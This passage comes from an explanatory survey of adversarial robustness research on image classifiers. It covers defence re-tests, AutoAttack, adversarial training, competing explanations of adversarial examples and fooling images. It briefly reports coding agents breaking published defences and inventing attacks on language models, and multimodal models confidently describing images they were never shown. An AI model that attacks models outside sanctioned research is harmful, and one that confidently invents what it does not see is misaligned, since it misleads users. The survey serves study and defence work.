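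They also broke the defence without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network with κ = 40, so that it misclassified them with high confidence, and all of them transferred to the distilled network.

### Nine defences re-tested

Projected gradient descent and the Carlini and Wagner attack soon became standard tests, and new defences appeared that withstood them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose defences whose designers claimed resistance to an attacker who knows the weights, and left out those with proofs. Seven of the nine relied on hidden gradients. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the designers' perturbation limits.

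Some defences hide the gradient by putting a step function in front of the network. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to run the network, but a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients. These gradients are slightly wrong, but good enough to guide an attack over many steps.

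Other defences add randomness, for example by resizing and padding each image at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw can be useless for the next, so Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many draws. The resizing defence's designers had dismissed an attack over many more random patterns as "computationally impossible".

A third group of defences runs a long computation on the image before classifying it. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to rewrite the image as a more probable one, and gradients through that many steps tend to vanish or explode. The smooth-approximation method also worked against PixelDefend.

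| Defence | Images | Accuracy its designers reported under attack | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cropping, compression and similar transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

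Attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.031 (an L-infinity limit), about 8 of the 256 brightness levels, except against the image transformations, whose designers used an L2 limit. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, probably because its adversarial training used a weak attack.

The designers' own results sometimes showed signs that their attack was faulty. Adversarial examples transferred from another network cut the accuracy of thermometer encoding to 67%, while the direct attack, with full knowledge of the weights, left it at 80%. An attacker who knows the weights can always ignore them and use the transferred examples, so a direct attack that does worse must be faulty. Athalye and colleagues list similar signs: one step works better than many, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based search misses,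 or a larger ε does not raise the success rate.

Every classifier should fail when ε is large enough. Mądry and colleagues cite a paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so the attack used in that paper must have been weak.

### AutoAttack

Athalye and colleagues had to study each defence and design an attack for it, which takes expertise and time. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning. They blamed many inflated results on a badly chosen step size, the usual loss function and reliance on a single attack.

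Their suite, AutoAttack, contains two versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size. Each starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, and resumes from the best point so far. One version uses the ordinary loss. The other uses a variant of

−(z_y − largest other score) / (largest score − third-largest score),

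where z_y is the score of the correct class. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so a network cannot hide its gradients by inflating its scores, as distilled networks do. The suite also includes FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

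Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 networks from recent papers, along with some randomised defences. For 48 of the 49, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper, and for 13 the drop was more than 10 percentage points. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy against projected gradient descent with the ordinary loss but 0% with the new loss. On another, FAB failed on every image, while random search cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. Either network would have seemed highly robust if tested only with the attack that failed.

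AutoAttack made results comparable, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool behind RobustBench. Croce and Hein, who introduced AutoAttack, recommended it as a minimal test. It is a fixed suite, so it can't be tailored to a new defence in the way that Athalye and colleagues had tailored their attacks by hand.

### AI agents that attack defences

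Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested whether language models could break defences. They collected 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return adversarial versions of the images within a fixed L-infinity limit. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy drops below half of its clean accuracy. In the conference version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences, and that an ensemble of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones.

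The earlier version reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences running in the required form, obtained usable gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13, and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. A defence can therefore survive an agent because its code is out of date. Some successes are also weaker than they look, since several defences already had published attacks and some implementations may have been poorly tuned.

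Stronger models have appeared since, so 37% probably understates what agents can now do. In *Claudini*, coding agents also invented algorithms for attacking language models, starting from more than 30 known methods. The best of these algorithms succeeded up to 80% of the time where existing methods stayed below 50%.

### The defence that lasted

Two of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues re-tested did not hide their gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training. The stronger one came from Mądry and colleagues, who framed adversarial training as a min-max problem of finding the weights that minimise the largest loss an attacker can cause within ε. They approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent, then updated the weights on the perturbed images in the usual way. A theorem due to Danskin shows that this update lowers the worst-case loss if the inner maximum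 is exact and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

The method needs large networks because a simple boundary may separate the training images without separating the boxes of size ε around them. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks this way, the networks predicted the same class for every image.

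On MNIST, their network classified 98.8% of the original test images correctly. With ε = 0.3, its accuracy fell to 95.6% under the fast gradient sign method and 89.3% under projected gradient descent with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.3% on the original images and, with ε = 8/255, 56.1% under the one-step attack and 45.8% under 20 steps. A similar network trained only on ordinary images classified 95.2% of the original CIFAR-10 images correctly, so adversarial training lowered accuracy on those images by 7.9 percentage points.

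Madry and colleagues released their code and invited others to attack their networks. Athalye and colleagues reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only to 47%, and AutoAttack later reduced it to 44.04%. These failures are much better evidence of robustness than a designer's own test, because skilled people with no stake in the defence designed attacks that broke competing defences, yet moved this estimate by only a few points. A better attack could still lower these figures.

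A proof can limit how far future attacks could lower the estimate of a network's accuracy under attack. For one MNIST network trained with provable guarantees, AutoAttack left 93.96% accuracy at ε = 0.3, and a verifier had proved that accuracy would be at least 93.32%. No future attack at that ε can therefore lower the estimate by more than 0.64 points.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Nearly all later progress on CIFAR-10 has built on adversarial training. Carmon and colleagues added extra data in 2019, and Gowal and colleagues were among those who added synthetic images in 2021. The network that now leads RobustBench comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The figures below are for an L-infinity ε of 8/255 under AutoAttack.

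| Year | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training with projected gradient descent | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra data | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2021 | Synthetic images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Progress on the leaderboard seems to have stalled. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the 2024 network first. *VanillaBench* (2026) took 98 CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard, and the newest of them also dates from 2024.

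Networks that classify larger photographs are harder to defend. The one ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested in the L-infinity norm in 2020 had a clean accuracy of 63.4% and a robust accuracy of 27.6%, at an ε of only 4/255.

### What more data and compute have bought

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether CIFAR-10 remained unsolved simply because nobody had trained on a large enough scale. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

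loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. A, B, E and the exponents come from the fit, and B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E stays the same.

By using the formula to allocate computation better, they matched the previous record with 20% less training computation and 70% less computation per prediction. A larger run then raised the record by about 3 points. That run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, partly because a ten-step attack on every batch makes each training step take about nine times as much computation.

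The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs. The estimate extrapolates far beyond anything they trained and assumes today's methods, so the exact number is not very reliable. But it makes it implausible that scale alone will bring models to human performance.

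They then showed people the images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimate that people would also score only about 90% on AutoAttack's images, because roughly one perturbed image in ten no longer looks like its original class. One picture of a horse, for example, had changed enough that people disagreed with the label. The network is not clearly wrong in such cases, so 100% robust accuracy is not a sensible target at this ε.

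### Is the problem nearly solved for small images?

That claim is defensible for MNIST at ε = 0.3, since attacks and proofs both give a figure above 93%. For CIFAR-10, the record of 73.71% looks better against the lower ceiling but is still about 16 points short of 90%. The remaining errors are mostly on images that people can still classify. CIFAR-10 is also an easy case, with ten classes and 32 × 32 pixel images.

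The record also applies to only one norm. RobustBench's L2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lets an attacker change a single colour value by about 16 times the L-infinity limit. The record network may therefore fail on perturbations that its test did not include.

Athalye and colleagues had already warned that training only on L-infinity perturbations gives limited protection under other norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench's L-infinity list and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points across several norms. Researchers have also worked much less on defences for other norms. *VanillaBench* found only 20 networks on the CIFAR-10 list for L2 attacks, about a fifth as many as on the L-infinity list.

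## Explanations of adversarial perturbations and the experiments that test them

Adversarial training makes networks harder to fool but doesn't explain why ordinary ones are so easy to fool. Szegedy and colleagues guessed in 2013 that tiny pockets of error lie close to almost every image. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes a classifier with this property, which sorts positive from negative numbers but gives the wrong answer for every rational number. A real number drawn at random is almost certainly irrational, so the classifier would pass any random test, yet every number has mistakes arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin object that the guess doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. Later explanations attribute the errors to the network's near-linearity, the position of its decision boundary,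 faint signals in the training data, or the way a network stores information.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close to linear, so many small changes in the direction of the gradient add up to a large change in the score. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, checked whether networks really are linear between an image and its adversarial example. They found an efficient way to compute exactly where a straight line passes from one linear piece of a ReLU network to the next:

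1. Along the line, the input to each neuron in the first layer changes at a constant rate. If it is 0.3 at one end and −0.1 at the other, it reaches zero three-quarters of the way along, and the ReLU switches off there.
2. Cut the line at every such point. The first layer is linear on each segment, so it maps the segment to another straight segment.
3. Repeat the procedure on each segment for the second layer, and so on up to the output.

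This often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 neurons, because a line crosses far fewer pieces than a region of inputs contains.

Sotoudeh and Thakur drew one line from an image to a version that the fast gradient sign method had made the network misclassify, and another from the same image to a version with a random perturbation of the same size. If the network were linear around the image, neither line would leave the linear piece it started in, but the gradient-sign lines crossed many pieces. In one set of tests on normally trained networks, these lines crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as the random lines. The ratio was between 0.99 and 1.76 for the middle half of the images. The networks were therefore usually less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

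A function can have many pieces and still be nearly straight if its slope hardly changes from one piece to the next. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this by comparing the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each later piece. The average error was more than 250%. This is strong evidence against a roughly constant gradient, but it doesn't show how much the gradient's direction changed. A gradient that grew to three and a half times its length without turning would also give an error of 250%. That growth would not change the perturbation chosen by the fast gradient sign method, which uses only the signs of the gradient's entries.

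They also found that networks trained to be robust crossed up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in input. If excessive linearity caused the vulnerability, one would expect robust networks to be less linear.

Tanay and Griffin had already objected to the argument about dimensions on the grounds that the effect of an aligned perturbation and the score it has to overcome both grow with the number of pixels. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, once on the standard 28 × 28 images and once on copies enlarged to 200 × 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make each one get 99% of the test digits wrong, they needed perturbations with an L2 size of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both are a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the large images have more than fifty times as many pixels.

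They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on these images ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey. A person would notice that change and also consider the grey image a borderline case. Linearity alone is therefore not sufficient to produce adversarial examples.

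The original argument's arithmetic is correct for a linear classifier, and a single gradient step often fools a deep network. But the experiments contradict the argument's claims that the network stays linear along that step and that this linearity causes its vulnerability.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that real images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. A decision boundary has to separate the classes within that part, but the boundary also extends outside it, where there are no training images to constrain its position. If the boundary lies at a shallow angle to the data, it can be very close to all the images and still separate the classes correctly.

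Suppose the images of one class lie near (−1, 0) and those of the other near (1, 0). The rule x₁ > 0 separates the classes, and so does x₁ + 10x₂ > 0, because x₂ is almost always very close to zero. The point (1, 0) is at distance 1 from the first boundary but only about 0.1 from the second, so an attacker can cross the second by lowering x₂ slightly. Random noise in a space with thousands of dimensions would rarely point in that direction.

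Tanay and Griffin measure how far a linear classifier's boundary tilts from that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class whose average image is closest. They prove that this tilt can make adversarial perturbations arbitrarily small without affecting accuracy. In their experiments, a strong penalty on large weights (regularisation) kept the classifier close to the nearest-centroid classifier and made adversarial examples weakest. With little regularisation, the boundary tilted to fit the training data, so they regard the strongest adversarial examples as a symptom of overfitting.

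Their mathematical analysis covers only linear classifiers. Overfitting also does not easily explain why Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. If each network's boundary tilted to fit chance patterns in its own training images, the two boundaries should tilt in different directions. A shared tilt is easier to explain if the directions with little variation help to tell the classes apart.

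### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that they do. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted so that its average is zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over all images. It is robustly useful if it still points to the right class after the worst allowed perturbation δ of each image:

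E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. For example, if every photograph of a cat were one brightness level darker than every photograph of a dog, brightness would identify the animal perfectly, but an attacker allowed to change each pixel by two levels could reverse the difference. Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy, so it does not favour ears and tails over brightness.

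To test whether adversarial perturbations contain such features, they relabelled a training set:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Take each training image, such as a picture of a cat, and choose a target class for it, either at random or by a fixed rule that always pairs the same two classes.
3. Perturb the image slightly so that the network assigns it to the target class, such as "dog".
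4. Label the perturbed image "dog".
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images with their new labels.
6. Test the new network on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

Almost every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person, but the new networks still classified many of the ordinary test images correctly. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got similar results. The table also includes Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with only a few broad classes.

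| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet | CIFAR-10, repeated by Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Relabelled, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With random targets, the visible content of an image is almost useless for predicting its new label, so the network has to learn mainly from the perturbation. If perturbations contained only quirks of the first network, learning them would not help with ordinary photographs. The fixed rule gives even stronger evidence, because a network that learned the visible content would label every cat "dog" in the test and score close to 0%. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned patterns that the perturbations share with real images of the target class.

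This could also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the fixed-rule images. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the kinds that had learned most from these images.

They then tried to remove the non-robust features by rebuilding the training images to preserve mainly what an adversarially trained network responds to. Ordinary training on these images gave some robustness. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, a network trained this way kept 42.2% accuracy under attack at ε = 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, while an adversarially trained network kept 83.2% at 3/255 and 61.6% at 8/255. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 seemed to use non-robust features, so the network had apparently still learned such features from the rebuilt images.

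### Objections to the relabelling experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh estimated that these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy reached with random targets, which leaves less for non-robust features to explain. This objection is weaker when targets follow the fixed rule, because the robust features of the original image then point to the wrong class and are much stronger than any traces in the perturbation.

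*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) objects that a network can learn in this way from wrongly labelled images without any perturbations. On this view, the new network learns what the first network learned, through the labels the first network assigned. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this is what they had proposed, because the new network could learn something useful only if the first network's features were useful. They added that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the second cannot simply be recovering the weights of the first. The reply is convincing, though the objection shows that relabelling alone can't establish how much of the useful information is in the perturbations.

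Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that come from faults in one network and not from anything in the data. The attack pushes one network towards the wrong class while keeping other, identically trained networks correct. Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with perturbations of this kind. Accuracy was 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with the fixed rule, about what guessing would give.

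Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, so the disagreement is about how common they are. To estimate this, Crawford and colleagues trained four copies of a network from different random starting points. They then measured how much an adversarial example made for the original network changed the copies' average output. If the change was less than a tenth of the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes, they treated the example as a bug. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that fell below that limit.

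| ε | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Bugs dominate when the attacker can make only tiny changes and almost disappear at the usual limit of 8/255. The measure assumes that anything identically designed copies share comes from the data, so a fault caused by the design would count as a feature.

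Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that keeps the loss low even when the network's weights change slightly. It removed many of the bugs but did not make features of the data harder to manipulate. The average L-infinity perturbation needed to manipulate them was 0.013 with or without the method, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. This is good evidence that the two kinds of error have different causes.

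### Units, directions and superposition

Non-robust features are properties of the data, and the relabelling experiment does not show how a network stores them. The other finding of the 2013 paper offers a clue. Researchers at the time often tried to understand a neuron by collecting the images that activated it most. Szegedy and colleagues did this for MNIST and found, for example, a neuron whose top images all had a rounded lower stroke. They then did the same for random directions in that layer, each a random weighted combination of all its neurons. The top images for each direction looked just as alike, and the same was true in AlexNet.

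The comparison was by eye and covered a limited number of examples, but it suggests that the meaningful quantities in a layer need not correspond to single neurons. A layer with n neurons has only n mutually perpendicular directions but far more that are nearly perpendicular. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have neurons, which they called superposition. Superposition works well when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any one input.

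The cost is interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give an example with two neurons and three features, stored in the directions

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), v₃ = (0.71, −0.71).

If the input contains amounts a₁, a₂ and a₃ of the features, the first neuron has the value a₁ + 0.71a₃ and the second has the value a₂ − 0.71a₃. The network identifies the strongest feature by computing a score for each one along its direction, so the scores of the first two features are the values of the two neurons.

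An input with amounts (0.4, 0.5, 0) of the three features gives first and second scores of 0.4 and 0.5 and a slightly negative third score, so the network correctly chooses feature 2. Adding 0.1 of feature 3 changes the first two scores to 0.471 and 0.429. The network then chooses feature 1, although the input still contains more of feature 2 than of any other feature. With a third neuron, all three directions could be at right angles, and feature 3 would not affect the other two scores. The arrangement of the directions matters as well as the number of neurons. If v₃ were (0.71, 0.71), adding feature 3 would raise the first two scores equally.

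### Experiments on small networks

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often each feature was present, from 100% to 10% of the time, since networks store more features when fewer occur together. Among 30 such networks, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to an L2 attack of 10% of the average input size, but vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

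They also ran the experiment in reverse and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per hidden unit. In the networks they compared, the average interference between features was about twice as high without adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable than others, as in the two-neuron example.

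Stevinson and colleagues used a classification task in which the correct answer is always computable. Each input contains some amount of evidence for every class, and the correct class is the one with the most. The network compresses the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. After a perturbation, the researchers can add up the evidence again and check that the correct class has not changed. They prove that the perturbation of a given L2 size that most favours class k over class j satisfies

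δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where W is the table of weights that compresses the input, and w_j and w_k are the weights that read the two scores from the compressed layer.

Projected gradient descent found perturbations close to this formula, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random perturbations give 0. This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the gap between the two scores. An attack that follows gradients should come close to it with or without superposition.

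In the control experiments, when the compressed layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Accuracy under attack was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, so crowding mattered more than the number of classes.

Superposition may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs for different classes varied independently, networks trained from different starting points arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. A stronger pattern of co-occurrence led all the networks to nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

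*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tried to connect this account with non-robust features. Elimadi used the same kind of network as Gorton and Lewis but multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6.0 and the other 70, labeled non-robust, by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 features at all four sparsity levels tested, while the ordinary network kept all 100 at the two highest sparsity levels. Adversarial training would then reduce superposition because it leaves fewer features to store.

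The experiment's design made this result likely. The attack could be up to a tenth of the average input size, which depends mostly on the large features. At 90% sparsity this limit was roughly 0.9, more than four times the largest value a non-robust feature could take, so the attack could overwhelm any of them. Elimadi also left out sparsity levels at which ordinary and adversarial training gave similar results. The experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by discarding non-robust features. It is not yet known whether this happens in image classifiers.

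### Superposition in image classifiers

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image classifier, so researchers measure superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. They applied them to versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that had received different amounts of adversarial training. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately the autoencoders reconstructed its activity, which suggests less superposition. This shows that robust training affects superposition, but it doesn't test whether superposition affects robustness. A classifier that had discarded its non-robust features would also give the same result.

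They also counted the active features in ResNet18 on 100,000 images. In the last stage, projected gradient descent raised the average count from 126 to 351, as expected if the attack worked by activating many interfering features. The fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128, so interference in that stage is unlikely to explain both attacks.

Stevinson and colleagues intervened more directly by putting a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and varying the layer's width. They used the weights after this layer to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of all the other classes. They then compared the predictions with real attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

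| Width of the layer, for ten classes | Correlation with prediction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The attacks closely followed the predicted interference in the narrow networks but hardly at all in the widest, where they were about as successful. Stevinson and colleagues cite the low accuracy at every width as evidence that vulnerability isn't due only to a lack of capacity. The low accuracy also indicates that interference in this layer was not the main cause of the errors, because removing most of it hardly helped. Interference in earlier layers, which the experiment did not vary, could still be responsible.

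### What is sufficient, what is necessary, and what would decide

The small networks show that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, and Stevinson and colleagues explicitly claim no more than that. Superposition is not necessary in general, because the linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 99% under attack, and it has no hidden layer in which to store superposed features. Tanay and Griffin would answer that the perturbations that fool this classifier are visible and roughly resemble the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, so they may tell us little about the faint, noise-like perturbations that fool deep networks. No experiment has yet shown that superposition is necessary for the faint ones.

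The relabelling experiment is good evidence that real image collections contain non-robust features and that attacks use them. Nakkiran's examples show that an attack can succeed without them. But the measurements by Crawford and colleagues suggest that, at the perturbation sizes researchers usually test, most attacks on ordinary networks rely on patterns that separately trained copies of a network share.

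That result does not distinguish between non-robust features and superposition, because either could produce it. Networks trained on the same data could share fragile features, or they could arrange more robust features so that they interfere with each other in the same way. Gorton and Lewis can also explain the relabelling experiment by supposing that a perturbation contains a mixture of useful features that interfere with the target.

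A more decisive test would reduce superposition throughout a real image classifier without changing its training data or objective. The classifier should become much more robust if interference is the main cause of its vulnerability, but should remain vulnerable if the main cause is fragile signals in the data, because those signals would still improve its accuracy. Gorton and Lewis say no method for reducing superposition in this way exists yet. The opposite test, removing non-robust features from the data, gave only 2.0% accuracy at ε = 8/255, but it was inconclusive because such features had apparently survived in the rebuilt images.

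Researchers could now test two explanations against each other by varying the penalty on large weights, a form of regularisation. Tanay and Griffin expect a stronger penalty to reduce tilting and make a classifier harder to fool. Stevinson and colleagues expect it to compress a network's features into fewer dimensions and increase interference. In their vision transformers, a stronger penalty reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation between predicted and actual attacks from 0.14 to 0.79. To decide between the two predictions, researchers would also have to measure how the size of the smallest successful perturbation changes as the penalty increases.

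## Other failures found by testing trained networks

Trained networks also fail in ways that don't involve a tiny change to a correctly classified image. Image classifiers give confident answers about images with no recognizable object, keep the same answer after the object in a picture has changed, and misclassify slightly rotated pictures. A proof of local robustness does not rule out any of these failures, and training for local robustness can make one of them worse.

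### Confident answers about meaningless images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, looked for images that a network would classify with high confidence, without starting from a photograph. They used an evolutionary algorithm:

1. For every class, store the image that has received the highest confidence so far.
2. Pick a stored image and change it slightly at random.
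3. Run the network on the changed image.
4. If the confidence for any class beats the stored record, replace the image stored for that class.
5. Repeat.

In one version, every pixel varied independently, producing images like television static. In the other, a small evolving network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns. On MNIST, both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, for images that look nothing like digits. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. Its median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though its confidence reached at least 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. With the regular patterns, AlexNet's median confidence was 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

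Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that the images would be recognisable. Many contain something typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". A classifier only has to tell its classes apart, so a feature unique to one class can be enough for it to choose that class, even if the rest of the object is missing.

The region of input space that a classifier assigns to a class can also be far larger than the area its training images occupy. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU networks almost always give high confidence far from that area. As an input is multiplied by a growing factor α, the neurons eventually stop switching on or off. The network is linear from there on, so the gap between the two highest scores generally grows in proportion to α. With two classes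 and a gap equal to α, the softmax gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−α), which is 73% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 10. Pixel values have an upper limit, so the confidence for a real image can't grow without bound, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out.

Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the networks with the evolved images as an extra class. Fifteen rounds of retraining did not help on MNIST. Retraining seemed to work better on ImageNet, where the median confidence for newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%.

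*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiments on AlexNet and two later classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. It added a simpler attack that starts from a black image, changes one random pixel at a time, and keeps each change that raises confidence in the target class. The table gives median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Network | Evolved patterns | SPOOF | Pixels SPOOF changed | SPOOF after retraining |
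|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% | 96.85% | 2.35% | 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 98.02% | 1.25% | 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% | 99.61% | 3.62% | 99.99% |

The attack on the retrained networks could try three times as many changes as the attack on the original networks. Retraining protected ResNet-50 against evolved static, reducing its median confidence from 79.51% to 2.60%, but SPOOF still fooled the retrained network. As with defences against small perturbations, resistance to one search was poor evidence of resistance to another.

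Models that combine vision and language have a related problem. Freiberger (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, made single images that scored highly for many unrelated captions in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models about images they had not supplied. On average, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. Testing a model with a missing image is different from testing it with a meaningless one, but in both cases the model should decline to answer.

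*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) comes closer to the original test by using blank and unrelated images. Before training, the models gave ungrounded answers in 45.0% to 88.2% of these cases, depending on the model. Training them to decline cut this to between 2.9% and 18.1%. They stopped answering when the image was blank, but they still made errors on mismatched images from the right field and declined some questions about valid images.

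### When the content changes and the answer does not

A network is excessively invariant when its output stays the same even though the true class of the image has changed, which is the reverse of an adversarial perturbation. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) studied this with an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can recover the image from them. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest.

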